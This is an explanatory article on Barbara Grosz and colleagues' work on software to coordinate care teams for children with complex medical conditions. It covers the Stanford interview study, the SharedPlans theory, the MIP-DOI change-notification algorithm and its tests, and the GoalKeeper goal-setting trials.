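# Barbara Grosz's work on AI for coordinating the care of children with complex conditions

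## Why is the care of these children hard to coordinate?

From about 2013, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford worked on software for the people who look after children with complex conditions. These children have several chronic illnesses and need many kinds of care. One child may have a pediatrician, half a dozen specialists, several therapists, a home aide and a teacher, as well as parents who deal with all of them. Grosz and her colleagues wanted to help these people work as a team, and they started by asking why that is so difficult.

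*Collaborative Health Care Plan Support* (Amir, Grosz and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an invented patient called Emmy. Emmy has had a progressive disease of the nervous system since birth. She walks unsteadily and has seizures and digestive trouble. Her parents hope she will soon use the toilet on her own so that they can enroll her in day care. At a routine appointment, her neurologist recommends a new drug to control the seizures better. The drug upsets her intestines, she struggles to use the toilet alone, and the plan for day care fails. If the neurologist had known about the plan, he might have suggested something else.

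Nobody in Emmy's story makes a medical mistake in the ordinary sense. The neurologist's job is to think about seizures, and the drug is a sensible choice for treating them. Her story is an illustration and isn't evidence about real clinics. The paper proposed a research program and took second place in the "Challenges and Visions" track of a conference on multi-agent systems (Computing Community Consortium, 2013). Interviews at Stanford provided evidence about real care teams over the following year.

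### Grosz and her collaborators

Grosz came to health care from research on conversation. The short biography in the abstract of her 2013 talk, *A Multi-Agent Systems "Turing Challenge"*, credits her with some of the earliest computer dialogue systems and with models of collaboration that other researchers built on. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018), Grosz explained that she moved from dialogue to collaboration partly because a program that takes part in a conversation about a joint task needs some model of that task. She and Candace Sidner formulated SharedPlans, a formal theory of what team members must believe and intend to act together. The first version covered two agents. Grosz and Sarit Kraus then extended it to any number, and the health care group later used it to guide their design.

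Ofra Amir did much of the health care work as her doctoral research at Harvard. She has since moved to the Technion in Haifa, and a 2026 paper by the Utah pediatrician Jody Lin and others lists her there. Krzysztof Gajos, also at Harvard, works on human-computer interaction. Sonja Swenson and the pediatrician Lee Sanders were the Stanford collaborators. Swenson and Amir conducted the interviews, most of them in Stanford's Complex Primary Care Clinic. Sanders co-directs the clinic, according to the Stanford d.school's profile *Lee Sanders*.

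The collaboration appears in print in May 2013, when Sanders is thanked for discussions in the Emmy paper and is a co-author of a workshop paper from the same week. In the workshop paper, *Information Sharing for Care Coordination*, Amir, Grosz and colleagues (2013) write that they had been working with a pediatrician and his team to learn what caregivers need and what existing systems lack. Early interviews with parents and caregivers had pointed to coordination as the need. According to a grant abstract on the database Grantome, Harvard brought models of teamwork and experience with interfaces that adapt to people, while the Stanford physicians brought knowledge of health communication and health services. Under the plan on Stanford Health Policy's project page, *Smart Agents to Reduce the Parent Health Literacy Burden*, Harvard researchers mentored by Grosz would build prototypes and Sanders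 would supervise the tests at his clinic.

Care coordination was one part of a wider project. Harvard CRCS's *Intelligent, Adaptive Systems for Health Care Informatics* also describes tools for helping patients prepare for appointments and for producing readable summaries of medical information. The coordination work became GoalKeeper, a web-based system for setting and following care goals.

### Care teams and care plans

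Medical papers usually call these patients "children with medical complexity". Kuo, McAllister and colleagues (2018), in *Care Coordination for Children With Medical Complexity*, treat them as a subset of children with special health care needs. One in five American families has a child in this much larger group. Children with medical complexity differ from the rest of the group in having both several chronic conditions and a range of providers, some in hospitals and some in the community.

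The care team is everyone who looks after one such child, including the parents. Its size depends on whom you count. Grosz put the usual number of care providers at 12 to 15. Kuo and colleagues reproduce a map that one parent drew of the care of her nine-year-old, Lily. It shows 58 professionals or supporting relationships, all of which the parent was managing. A year later, although Lily's condition had not changed, the family had cut the number to 46 after going through the map with her doctors and finding that some of the care was redundant.

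A care plan is a shared document that sets out goals for the child, the actions towards them and who is responsible for each. In 2015 Amir, Grosz and colleagues, in *From Care Plans to Care Coordination*, gave the example of a family that wants to go to Disneyland in three months. The plan has three actions:

| Action | Who is responsible | What has to be true before the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
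| Adjust the seizure medication | Parent, primary care doctor, neurologist | Fewer seizures |
| Change tube feeding from a continuous flow to separate feeds, with at least four hours off the tube | Parent, primary care doctor, nutritionist, lung specialist | No vomiting during feeds |
| Get portable oxygen for naps at the park and train the parents to use it | Parent, primary care doctor, lung specialist, home nurse, respiratory therapist | Parents are comfortable with the oxygen |

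The plan deliberately pairs a family's goal with medical actions, because the Chronic Care Model, the dominant American framework for treating chronic illness, asks for plans organized around the whole person (for example, whether the child is ready for school) instead of around organs. The example also shows why one document is useful. It lists the lung specialist in the row about feeding because breathing and feeding often affect each other. If Emmy had had a plan like this, with day care at the top, her neurologist could have seen that goal before choosing a drug.

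Experts have recommended care plans for years, and Amir and colleagues cite research in which integrated plans improved coordination, but clinics rarely use them. The Stanford study was an attempt to find out why.

### The Stanford study

The study ran for ten months in 2013 and 2014. Amir and Swenson visited the clinic in July, November and March, and spoke with or observed 34 people. Thirteen were parents. Four, whose children were between eighteen months and four years old, gave individual interviews of about an hour. The other nine, who had teenagers and mentored newer parents, met as a two-hour focus group. The medical staff included four primary care doctors, four specialists (a neurologist, a lung specialist, a neonatologist and a cardiologist) and eight physical and occupational therapists in three small groups. Amir and Swenson also watched two of the primary care doctors at work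 for two to three hours. The remaining five people were a care coordinator, a social worker, the director of family-centered care and two program directors. The therapists and the social worker came from a nearby clinic that shares many patients with Stanford's.

The questions covered practical matters, such as who was on the team, whether people set goals, and how they found out what the others were doing. Amir and colleagues then sorted their notes and transcripts into clusters, a method called affinity diagramming, and revised the clusters over several sessions until they had a set of themes. One theme was parents' frustration that providers do not talk to each other.

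This method can identify the kinds of problems that exist, but it is poor at measuring how common they are. When the paper refers to "some" specialists, it means some of only four. The parents' children had teams of 10 to 15 providers, including people such as teachers and home health aides. Amir and Swenson interviewed nobody in those roles, so the study describes the teams only as clinic staff and parents saw them. The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions with specialists, therapists and the social worker, but relied on notes for parents and primary care doctors. The study was also limited to one university hospital and its neighbor. Stanford had a special program for these children and was already trying to hold team meetings, so I would guess that an ordinary practice does worse, though the study cannot settle this.

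### Five features of the teamwork

Amir and colleagues concluded that these teams differ from those that earlier researchers had studied, and they named the difference FLECS, after five features: flat structure, loose coupling, extended duration, continual revision and syncopated time scales. The list is an interpretation of the interviews. A year earlier, in *AI Support of Teamwork for Coordinated Care of Children with Complex Conditions*, a short paper on the same study, Amir, Grosz and colleagues had identified three characteristics: the diversity of the members, their different time scales, and each provider's membership in many such teams at once. Of these three, only the time scales have their own letter in FLECS.

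A *flat structure* means, in Grosz's words, that "no one is in charge". On a hospital ward, a charge nurse can reschedule the day's operations and tell everyone. Earlier studies of home care teams described a case manager who sets the overall plan. A child with complex conditions has nobody in that position, so the team has to agree on its goals, and at Stanford it mostly did not try. Providers set goals separately, if at all. Therapists were the most used to setting goals and typically chose two or three to do with movement and feeding, such as getting from sitting to standing. One specialist asked every family for its top priority and thought this was one of his most helpful questions. Another usually raised goals only when a child was in the hospital, had a life-shortening diagnosis or was near the end of life. Parents said that goals never came up with some doctors. Parents then had to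 rank the goals themselves, because "everyone wants to work on everything".

Most of the time the team's tasks are *loosely coupled*, meaning people can carry them out separately. The neurologist does not need the details of the exercises that will get a child walking, and sending them would waste everyone's time. Coordination is hard because the tasks sometimes do affect each other. If the gastroenterologist decides to start feeding a child by mouth instead of through a tube, the nutritionist and the occupational therapist need to know, and so does the respiratory therapist, who works on the child's breathing. To recognize who needs to know, the gastroenterologist has to know roughly what the others are doing. Providers at Stanford generally did not. Only the family, and sometimes the primary care doctor, knew who everyone on the team was. One parent described a medical team that followed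 a child's swallowing through tests one to three times a year and occupational therapists who worked on feeding day to day, with little conversation between them. This is the closest the published findings come to Emmy's situation. They show that providers lacked knowledge of each other's work, which could let one treatment undermine another, but they include no actual case in which this happened.

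*Extended duration* means that plans run for months or years, during which the child grows, the illness changes and people join and leave the team. When Emmy starts school, her teachers and the school nurse join the team and have to learn what to watch for. Providers disagreed about how far ahead one can plan. Therapists set goals for six to twelve months. Specialists usually gave no dates, and one said "The timeline is the next visit" because too much was beyond the parents' control. Amir and colleagues regard long duration and loose coupling as inherent in this kind of care, so their findings concentrate on the other three features.

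*Continual revision* made care hard to coordinate because providers did not revise a common plan. Each changed his or her own part when the child came in, typically without coordinating with anyone. Team plans, where they existed, went out of date because people rarely consulted or updated them. Some plans had no goals. One primary care doctor's version of a plan listed diagnoses, a general assessment, medicines to take and tests to do. A parent complained of being given "a set of tests and it is not clear what the plan is".

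The clinic tried to coordinate care through meetings, which seemed to help, but it could not hold enough of them. In "PACT chats", core members of the team, chosen by the family, worked out a plan together, and they followed up in smaller "status chats". A specialist called the PACT chats "totally not scalable" because they took a long time and everyone had to be free at once. The status chats happened only if a provider remembered to start them. When a child was in the hospital with something severe, the staff might call a care conference, which people found very helpful for reaching a shared understanding. But these conferences were rare, and few of the providers who saw the child outside the hospital attended.

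Finally, team members work on *syncopated time scales*, meaning mismatched ones. Therapists saw a child one to three times a week, while primary care doctors saw the same child three or four times a year and specialists two or three times, with extra visits for acute problems. As a result, each had information about the child from a different date. They also wanted different information. One parent said that a doctor who asks whether a girl is walking expects a yes or a no, while a physical therapist asks how she is walking and how much progress she has made.

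### Too little information and too much

Providers complained both that they could not get information and that they got too much of it. The members of a team often work for different organizations and cannot read each other's notes. Those who do have access face a massive record and say they often miss what matters in it. The records also tend to lack things providers would like to know, such as the family's social circumstances. One specialist relied on "my own savvy" to work out what had happened since the last visit, and on a phone call if it was something big.

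Within the hospital, a doctor can copy a colleague on a note. The colleague then has to read a whole treatment plan to find the line meant for him, and the sender never learns whether he read it. The specialist who pointed this out admitted that he didn't always review his own chart promptly. Opening all the records to everyone would therefore improve access but give providers even more to read. They lacked a way to pick out the few facts that a particular colleague needed, which is hard for a sender who doesn't know the colleague's plans.

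Amir and colleagues cite earlier research on medical practices, which found that electronic records help coordination within an organization but do little for coordination between organizations. It also found that the records suit billing better than they suit patients or providers.

Without a better system, parents carried messages between the child's providers. They did not enjoy doing this, and they forgot details. One specialist described hearing from a family that something had happened and that they had gone to the doctor, but having no idea what the doctor had thought. Parents had to explain the child's condition again to each new provider and whenever they called after hours. They felt especially short of information when the child came home from the hospital and they took over responsibility.

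A subtler problem is that parents tailor what they say to each specialist, telling the neurologist about seizures and the gastroenterologist about feeding. This is considerate, and most people would probably do the same in a short appointment. But it can also keep Emmy's neurologist from hearing about a hope for day care, because day care doesn't seem related to neurology.

### The ten principles and the problem of setting goals

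While the study was going on, a panel was describing good care planning. *Achieving a Shared Plan of Care with Children and Youth* (McAllister, 2014), a report for the Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health, lists ten principles that families, clinicians, care coordinators and policymakers had agreed on. Under these principles, families take an active part in care. Team members communicate clearly and promptly, understand the child as a whole, trust one another and can get the information they need. They work from shared goals and agreed actions, check progress and adjust the plan, and prepare for transitions such as starting school or leaving the hospital. Everyone uses one common plan document, and care is well coordinated across organizations as a result.

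Amir and colleagues compared these ten principles with their interviews and found obstacles to nine. They had not studied the tenth, trust, though they remark that team members do not all know each other. The comparison is useful as a checklist of what was missing, but it is not an independent test, because Sanders was one of the advisors on McAllister's report and the foundation works in alignment with the children's hospital where the study took place. The principles are also ideals that few clinics would have met, and McAllister herself notes that there was no consensus on what a care plan should contain or how to make one.

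It seems software could help with some of the obstacles, such as the lack of a common document and the messages that go to nobody or to everybody. But the difficulty with goals starts before anyone has one to write down. Parents had little experience of setting goals and were often uncomfortable doing it. One therapist said that some parents ask for something specific, such as the child not tripping when walking, while others just want their child "to be better". A specialist found that the question took many patients aback, and tended to offer them ideas. Doctors were often no more practiced than the parents, since most of their patients have one condition and do not need a team to agree on anything. Amir and colleagues say that technology alone will not fix this, and that it will probably take better training for providers and mentoring for families.

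## What did the team design, and how does it decide whom to tell?

Grosz and her colleagues proposed a kind of software before they had finished the interviews. In the 2013 paper that introduced Emmy, Amir and colleagues called it CASPERs, for "Care Augmenting Software PartnERs". These software agents would work alongside the care team, perhaps as phone apps, part of a website or a more active kind of medical record.

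CASPERs would help manage a plan that keeps changing. When a new treatment clashed with an existing goal, they would alert the right people in time. They would also attend appointments, "whispering in the ear" of the people there. In Emmy's case, her parents' agent would look up the new seizure drug while the neurologist was proposing it, and prompt the parents to ask about side effects or alert the pediatrician. The agents would also call on a crowd of volunteers and workers, from doctors to people with no medical training, to put medical information into plain words and fit the plan to the family's circumstances, such as not having a car.

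The paper acknowledged that much of this was beyond the technology of 2013. An agent listening to a conversation would have to keep track of what several people believed and intended, and judge when an interruption would do harm. Amir and colleagues worried that interrupting patients too early might make them less confident or less inclined to think for themselves. In their workshop paper from the same week, they focused on the narrower job of deciding what information to pass on. They thought agents were unlikely to replace caregivers in complex treatment decisions. They planned to compare agents that shared information without asking to agents that only made suggestions, which a person could reject.

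### The five conditions of SharedPlans

To work out what the software should do, the team went back to SharedPlans, the theory of Grosz and Kraus. It starts from the observation that a group's plan is more than a collection of individual plans. In their 2015 paper on the Stanford study, Amir and colleagues list five conditions for acting together:

1. Each member commits to the group's carrying out the activity.
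2. The members agree on a "recipe", meaning a way of carrying it out, and share the belief that they are using it. The recipe can be partial, and the members can expand or revise it later.
3. They agree on who does which task, according to what each is able to do.
4. Each member commits to doing his or her own tasks.
5. Each member commits to the others' succeeding in theirs.

Emmy's neurologist met the fourth condition and did his own task well, but he still ruined the plan for day care. He and the parents had not agreed on a recipe that included day care, and he could not support a goal he did not know about.

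The conditions require only those who carry out a task to know its recipe in detail. But someone committed to the whole activity and to her colleagues' success must tell them about a change that might make them fail. So a gastroenterologist who moves a child from tube feeding to feeding by mouth has to tell the respiratory therapist and the others whose work this affects, but does not have to send them her full treatment plan. Similarly, a physical therapist who learns that a child's seizures have worsened should tell the neurologist and the primary care doctor, who are adjusting the medicine.

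Amir and colleagues chose SharedPlans because a care team never has a complete plan from the start. Two of the main alternative formal theories of teamwork, Joint Intentions and Planned Team Activity, assume that the team does.

SharedPlans, however, was designed for building computer agents, and a programmer can give agents the beliefs the theory requires but can't do the same for care providers. The Stanford providers mostly did not know what their colleagues were doing, so the software would have to make up for the gaps in their knowledge.

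### From the theory to GoalKeeper

Amir and colleagues derived three design principles from the conditions. The care plan should be "ever present", in a form that suits each person's role and the occasion, because people cannot follow a recipe or division of tasks they never see. The system should help members share information efficiently so they can avoid undermining each other's work. Since the recipe is partial and keeps changing, members should be able to revise their own parts easily without conflicting with anyone else's.

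Amir and colleagues tried to do all this with GoalKeeper, a design they published in 2014. Its basic elements were goals, actions towards the goals and status updates. Parents and providers would write the plan together and assign people to each goal and action. Everyone could see the plan and choose how much detail to view. During an office visit, for example, a doctor could look at the family's goals alongside the medical record. This feature also drew on Edwin Hutchins, who studied how groups think and found that people absorbed in a narrow task tend to lose sight of the overall goal.

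Parents would supply most of the updates on progress, because they see the child far more than anyone else does and providers already have a medical record to fill in. The team also hoped that parents would have more of a say in appointments if they brought their own data.

In the 2014 design, any team member could add or change goals and actions, and GoalKeeper would notify the colleagues whom the change concerned. The design relied on people to notice conflicts. Clinics eventually tested a simpler version. According to *Novel Web-Based Technology to Promote Goal-Setting in Complex Chronic Illness* (2026), it had one module for eliciting goals and another for tracking them.

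### Learning who works on what

Earlier methods for deciding what teammates should tell each other calculated the value of a message from a full model of the possible actions, situations and goals. Care teams rarely write such a model down. In *To Share or Not to Share?*, Amir, Grosz and Stern (2014) relaxed this requirement for what they called the "single agent in a team decision" problem, where one member gets news that nobody had foreseen. Their method still needed beliefs about the teammates' plans, a value for each task and a penalty for each message. It worked well in a board game where all of these were available, with an average score within 15 percent of that of a policy given all the possible news in advance.

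Two years later, in *Mutual Influence Potential Networks* (2016), Amir, Grosz and Gajos presented a method that no longer required a plan. It infers who works on what from what people do. It also takes advantage of the teamwork's long duration, which is otherwise a problem. A neurologist may change a child's treatment many times, but she will probably keep treating the same kinds of problems and affecting the same colleagues.

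The record of this activity is a Mutual Influence Potential Network, or MIP-Net. Each person and each item in the shared work is a point in the network. The items could be paragraphs in a document or actions in a care plan. The network changes after every session, meaning one person's visit to the shared work, under a simple rule:

- Add 1 to the link between the person and each item he or she changed.
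- Add 1 to the link between every two items the person changed in that session.

Here is an invented example with a care plan. All the links start at zero.

| Session | Person | Items changed | Links that rise to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Respiratory therapist | Oxygen, feeding | Respiratory therapist–oxygen, respiratory therapist–feeding, oxygen–feeding |
| 2 | Physical therapist | Walking exercises, leg braces | Physical therapist–exercises, physical therapist–braces, exercises–braces |
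| 3 | Gastroenterologist | Feeding (from tube to mouth), reflux medicine | Gastroenterologist–feeding, gastroenterologist–reflux medicine, feeding–reflux medicine |

If the gastroenterologist changed the same two items again at the next visit, the three links in the last row would rise to 2.

Now the respiratory therapist comes back to the plan. Four items have changed since his last session, and the system may show him only two. An algorithm called MIP-DOI ranks them. DOI stands for "degree of interest", an idea that George Furnas introduced in the 1980s for deciding which parts of a large structure to show a user. The formula is:

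DOI(o | p, f) = α·API(o) + β1·D(o, p) + β2·D(o, f)

Here *o* is an item that has changed, *p* is the person, and *f* is the item the person starts working on in this session, if the system can identify it. API(o), the "a priori importance", is the total weight of all the item's links, so it is high for anything the team works on a lot. D is closeness in the network, between the item and the person or between the item and the starting item. (The authors call it distance, but a higher value means closer.) The numbers α, β1 and β2 set how much each part counts. The system shows the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed limit.

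The closeness of *x* and *y*, D(x, y), depends on the neighbors they share. Each point linked to both contributes 1 divided by the logarithm of the total weight of its links, and D(x, y) is the sum of these contributions. A shared neighbor with few links therefore counts for more than one linked to almost everything.

If only closeness to the person counts, β1 is 1 and the other two numbers are 0. The respiratory therapist and feeding share one neighbor, oxygen, whose links add up to 2, so feeding scores 1/log 2, or 1.44, using natural logarithms. The therapist and the reflux medicine also share a neighbor, feeding, whose links add up to 4, so the medicine scores 1/log 4, or 0.72. The exercises and the braces share no neighbor with him and score 0. He sees the change in feeding, as SharedPlans would require, and also a change to a medicine he has never dealt with.

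The system linked feeding to oxygen because the therapist once changed both in the same session, not because anyone had entered the fact that feeding affects breathing. But people can also change two items together only because both came up at the same appointment, and the network would link those too.

The opposite error, failing to tell someone who needs to know, matters more for Emmy. If nobody has ever changed the seizure medicine and the toilet training together, and no other item connects them, the neurologist's closeness to toilet training is zero, and only the general importance term could bring it to his attention. The algorithm is therefore poor at catching the first conflict between two treatments, which is when the damage occurred in Emmy's case.

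In *Personalized Change Awareness* (2019), Amir, Grosz and colleagues refined the update rule in two ways. Large changes add more to a link than small ones, and unused links weaken. After each session, the system multiplies every link between two items that the person did not change together by a decay factor, such as 0.9. It does the same to the links between that person and the items he or she did not change. In the invented example, the link between oxygen and feeding would have fallen to 0.81 by the time the respiratory therapist returned.

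### Tests on simulated teams and Wikipedia

Amir and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated teams, where they could know which changes were relevant. Five simulated partners colored the points of a graph, trying to avoid giving connected points the same color. Each worked mainly on one part of the graph and did not see the others' latest colors. Before each turn, the algorithm chose three changes to report, without knowing which points were connected. A report counted as relevant if it was about a point connected to one the partner was about to color.

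When the algorithm ranked changes by closeness to the partner's starting point, 40 percent of its reports were relevant in the first fifteen rounds and 69 percent after that. When it ranked them by closeness to the partner, 33 percent and 42 percent were relevant in the same two periods. With random choice, the figure was about 27 percent. These results show that the network can recover a hidden structure, but the simulation made this fairly easy because the partners tended to change connected points together, which is the pattern the network records.

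The Wikipedia test used real people's work. For 24 of the site's "featured" articles, Amir and colleagues had the algorithm go through the revision history and predict which paragraphs the next author would edit. They measured the share of its top five paragraphs that the author did edit:

| Method | Share correct in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| General importance only | 0.877 |
| Importance and closeness to the author, equally | 0.843 |
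| Closeness to the author only | 0.814 |
| Most recently edited | 0.718 |
| Most frequently edited | 0.711 |
| Random choice | 0.695 |

All three versions of MIP-DOI beat the simpler methods. But the best one did not take the author into account, so it would have given everyone the same list. Amir and colleagues were not surprised, since Wikipedia authors rarely divide up an article and most edit it only once. Taking the author into account did help with eight of the articles, which were typically longer. The researchers expected personalization to matter more in teams with clear roles, which care teams have.

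A prediction of what people will edit can also miss what they need to know. Amir and colleagues assumed that authors would care about changes to paragraphs they were going to edit, which seems reasonable for Wikipedia but less so for care. Emmy's neurologist needed to know about toilet training, although he would never have edited that part of her plan.

### The writing experiment

In the 2019 experiment, Amir and colleagues tested whether personalized filtering helps people work. They split 18 undergraduates into six teams of three. Each team updated summaries of three news stories (Brexit, the attempted coup in Turkey and the American primaries) in Google Docs over seven to ten days. Two members had their own specialties, such as politics and economics, and the third looked after the whole document. In each session the specialists had twelve minutes to work ten news items into the document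 without contradicting or repeating what was already there. The students took turns and could not talk to each other.

When a student returned to a document, the system highlighted changes the others had made. For one story it highlighted every change, typically 10 to 15. For another it highlighted a random selection of up to five, and for the remaining story up to five that MIP-DOI had chosen. Every team worked under all three conditions. The formula differed slightly from the one above. It left out the starting item, because the system could not determine where a student would begin, and added a term for closeness to the rest of the section. Closeness to the student had 80 percent of the weight and general importance had 10 percent.

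| Average result | All changes | Random few | Personalized few |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload, as students rated it (5 to 35, lower is better) | 21.6 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| News items added, out of ten | 5.67 | 6.92 | 6.92 |
| Quality of the text (1 to 3, higher is better) | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.80 |

Showing fewer changes made the work easier and faster, whichever changes were shown. Random filtering reduced the workload as much as personalized filtering did, and the specialists added the same number of items. The gains over the usual practice of showing everything are therefore evidence that people were seeing too much, not evidence for the algorithm.

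The case for choosing carefully depends on quality scores, which were 0.05 points higher on a three-point scale with personalized filtering than with random filtering. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither kind of filtering differed significantly from showing everything. Most of the difference came from where students put new text. The judges marked down 29 percent of the items for placement under random filtering and 19 percent under personalized filtering. Personalized filtering had no advantage on contradictions, which are closer to what went wrong for Emmy. The judges marked down 33 percent of its items for conflict, compared with 30 percent for random filtering and 39 percent when students saw everything.

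The students' opinions were mixed. They were less likely to call the highlighted changes unhelpful when the selection was personalized. But there was no significant difference in their questionnaire answers about whether the changes had helped them place their edits and fit them to others' work, or in how they ranked the three methods at the end. Half of the students who looked after a whole document liked seeing everything best, and the other half liked it least.

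Neither the Wikipedia test nor the writing experiment involved patients, and wrongly hiding a change does much less harm in a news summary than in a child's treatment. In 2016 Amir and colleagues wrote that they were building the algorithm into their care-plan system to notify providers of information likely to affect their work.

One of two limits they name for use in children's care is that the algorithm starts slowly, because it first needs information from several sessions. They do not expect this to be a serious problem for shared documents, since a new document has little to keep track of. The students' teams gave it useful information within four rounds. But a specialist who sees a child two or three times a year would take a year or more to reach four sessions, and the child may be seriously ill from the first day. One remedy they suggest is to start the network with existing medical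 knowledge about which conditions and treatments are related.

The other limit is that people's roles shift. Fading links help, but someone has to choose how fast they fade. A therapist keeps getting news about a problem she no longer treats if the links fade too slowly, while a cardiologist's links disappear between visits if they fade too fast.

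## Did GoalKeeper help families and clinicians?

In July 2016 the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health, began funding the work. The grant, R01 CA204585, ran for four years and provided $416,894 in the first. According to the abstract on Grantome, the researchers planned to develop algorithms that reason about a plan from partial information, build GoalKeeper, and identify a vocabulary that families and clinicians could use to discuss goals. They also planned to assess whether "intelligent information sharing" could help care teams make real use of care plans.

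The MIP-Net work covered the project's algorithms. The clinical side led to three publications, in 2020, 2022 and 2026, all with the pediatrician Jody Lin as first author and Grosz as a co-author.

### What parents said about making decisions

Lin, Clark and colleagues (2020) interviewed 32 parents of children under 12, some in the hospital and some in clinics, for *Parent Perspectives in Shared Decision-Making for Children With Medical Complexity*. They asked about shared decision-making, in which parents and clinicians choose a treatment together. Half the households had an income below $50,000, 47 percent of the parents had low health literacy, and five did the interview in Spanish.

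The themes fell into three groups: the people taking part, what they know, and the context. *2240 Shared decision making in child health* (Lin, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a conference abstract on the same project, gives more detail. Parents worried about how uncertain their child's future was, and they described conflict with providers and decisions that depended on providers' schedules. They also cared about how much say they had and where their information came from.

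Lin and colleagues saw three main ways to improve decisions: give parents a decision timeline, deliberately include the family's preferences and values, and address uncertainty. GoalKeeper came closest to the second, since it started by asking parents about their wishes and worries. It also put a date on each goal, which helps somewhat with timing, but it had no feature specifically for uncertainty.

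### What the tested version could do

The team refined GoalKeeper with small groups of parents and providers, first on paper and then on screen. In early prototypes, parents typed in the goals. This made parents more stressed and doctors less engaged, so in the final version the provider asked the questions and did the typing.

*Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of Family-Centered Technology in Complex Care* (Lin, 2022) illustrates the result with an invented seven-year-old, Alex. His parents and the provider look at the screen together during a routine visit. The parents answer the first prompt, about wishes, worries and concerns, by saying that Alex is missing school and not sleeping enough. The next prompt is for a goal that is specific, measurable and tied to a date. They get stuck, look through sample goals, and settle on Alex being more awake at school within two months,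 through a change in his seizure medicine. A button copies the text so the provider can paste it into the medical record. The provider then assigns a form for the parents to track his sleep and school attendance at home.

GoalKeeper did little else. The two papers on the trial describe only one kind of automatic message, a weekly email reminding parents to log in. The research team had meant to include MIP-DOI, but neither paper describes it or any other automatic sharing of information among the care team. GoalKeeper also left out the actions towards each goal, because providers already had too much to document, so it did not hold a full care plan by the definition used so far.

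MIP-DOI would have had little team activity to learn from anyway, because GoalKeeper served only one parent and one medical provider per child, and only the provider could create or change a goal. Alex's therapists and teacher were not included. GoalKeeper also relied on parents to enter updates on a child's condition between visits, although Stanford Health Policy had described plans for interfaces that would collect them unobtrusively.

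The trial therefore tested whether a structured conversation about goals, followed by optional tracking, improves care as parents see it. It could not show whether software can work out whom to tell about a change. Yet the trial's registration, Stanford University's *GoalKeeper* (2018), is officially titled "Intelligent Information Sharing: Advancing Teamwork in Complex Care" and describes a system that supports coordination across multiple providers.

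### What families and clinicians did with it

Lin's 2022 study covers the 35 families in the trial who received GoalKeeper and the 11 providers who used it with them. Five providers worked in Stanford's complex care clinic and six in neurology.

Using GoalKeeper in the exam room went well. Thirty-four of the 35 families set goals with their provider. The other family didn't because their child turned out to have an acute problem that took up the visit. The families set 87 goals in all, most often about development, nutrition and seizures.

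At home, however, 19 of the 35 parents never entered anything in the tracking forms, 13 entered data one to ten times, and three did so more often. Providers looked at the tracked data a median of 0.5 times during the study, and none looked more than twice.

People who answered the exit survey mostly liked GoalKeeper. Thirteen of 19 parents would recommend it to other parents, one would not, and five were undecided. Six of nine providers would recommend it to colleagues. Only half of the providers who answered the question thought it fit into their workflow.

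Sixteen of the 35 parents had dropped out by then, so these figures may overstate GoalKeeper's benefits. Lin reports no significant differences between parents who gave interviews and those who didn't, apart from one type of implant their children had. But in the study's table, 4 of the 19 interviewed parents were Hispanic, compared with 10 of the 17 others. Fisher's exact test on those counts alone gives a P value of .04, so chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 4 percent of the time.

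To find out what helped and what got in the way, three researchers coded the exit interviews using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a standard checklist of factors that affect whether a new practice takes hold. They rated each factor from −2 (a strong barrier) to +2 (a strong help):

| Factor | Parents | Providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling that current care needs to change | +1 | 0 |
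| Belief in setting goals | +1 | +1 |
| Readiness to keep using it | +1 | 0 |
| Ease of putting it into practice | +1 | 0 |
| Advantage over the alternatives | 0 | 0 |
| Fit with existing routines and systems | −1 | −1 |
| Room to adapt it to one's needs | −1 | −1 |

Parents and providers believed in the goal-setting, but the software was awkward to use. It was separate from the medical record and the patient portal, which had let the team revise it quickly but meant that people needed another login, at a web address they had to find in an old email. One parent, already "tethered" to the hospital's portal for bills and appointments, could not get into GoalKeeper at the time of the interview.

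Parents also wanted some sign that the provider was reading what they entered, and providers wanted reliable data from parents before they would look, so each had a reason to wait for the other. Having providers enter the goals caused trouble here too, because parents could not update a goal that no longer mattered without going back to the provider.

Lin concludes that sustained use depends on integrating such tools into the electronic record. This is plausible, and nearly everyone asked for it, but the study had no integrated version for comparison. Even with integration, parents would have little reason to keep entering data if they got no reply.

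The best evidence that talking about goals helped is what clinicians said they learned. One neurologist explained that neurologists try by default to get seizures to zero, but a family might care more about their child being able to eat some food than about halving the seizures. A higher dose might leave the child drooling or too sleepy to eat. Emmy's neurologist missed this trade-off, and it came up here because someone asked the family about goals. Two other providers felt they were already having such conversations and found GoalKeeper redundant, though they too adopted parts of it.

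### The randomized trial

*Novel Web-Based Technology to Promote Goal-Setting in Complex Chronic Illness* compares the 35 GoalKeeper families with 32 who received usual care. The trial used a "stepped-wedge" design. Every provider first gave usual care for at least three weeks, while researchers recruited control families from their clinic. The providers then switched to GoalKeeper at three-week intervals, in random order, and the researchers recruited different families for the GoalKeeper group.

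If families are randomized individually, a doctor who has learned to ask about wishes and worries may ask control families about them too. The design avoids this problem. But control families enroll earlier on average, so other changes over time can look like effects of GoalKeeper.

The researchers approached 124 eligible parents, enrolled 67 between April 2019 and December 2020, and followed them until March 2021. Everyone involved knew who was using GoalKeeper. Parents had to speak English and have internet access at home. More than three-quarters had at least some college education, so they were probably better placed to use GoalKeeper than many of the parents in the earlier interviews.

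Parents rated their care on a five-point scale right after the visit and again a month later. The questions came from the Patient Assessment of Chronic Illness Care, which is based on the Chronic Care Model. The primary outcome was the change in the five questions about goal-setting. The table gives average scores, with higher being better except for distress:

| Outcome | Usual care | GoalKeeper | P value |
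| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-setting (primary outcome) | 2.57, then 2.15 | 2.41, then 2.36 | .06 |
| Problem-solving | 3.03, then 2.55 | 2.55, then 2.63 | .07 |
| Care coordination | 2.27, then 1.67 | 2.00, then 1.89 | .08 |
| Overall quality of care | 2.62, then 2.12 | 2.32, then 2.29 | .04 |
| Parents reporting high-quality shared decisions | 73%, then 74% | 69%, then 70% | .70 |
| Communication with the provider (1 to 5, asked once) | 4.66 | 4.60 | .71 |
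| Parenting distress (12 to 60, asked once) | 22.2 | 27.9 | .02 |

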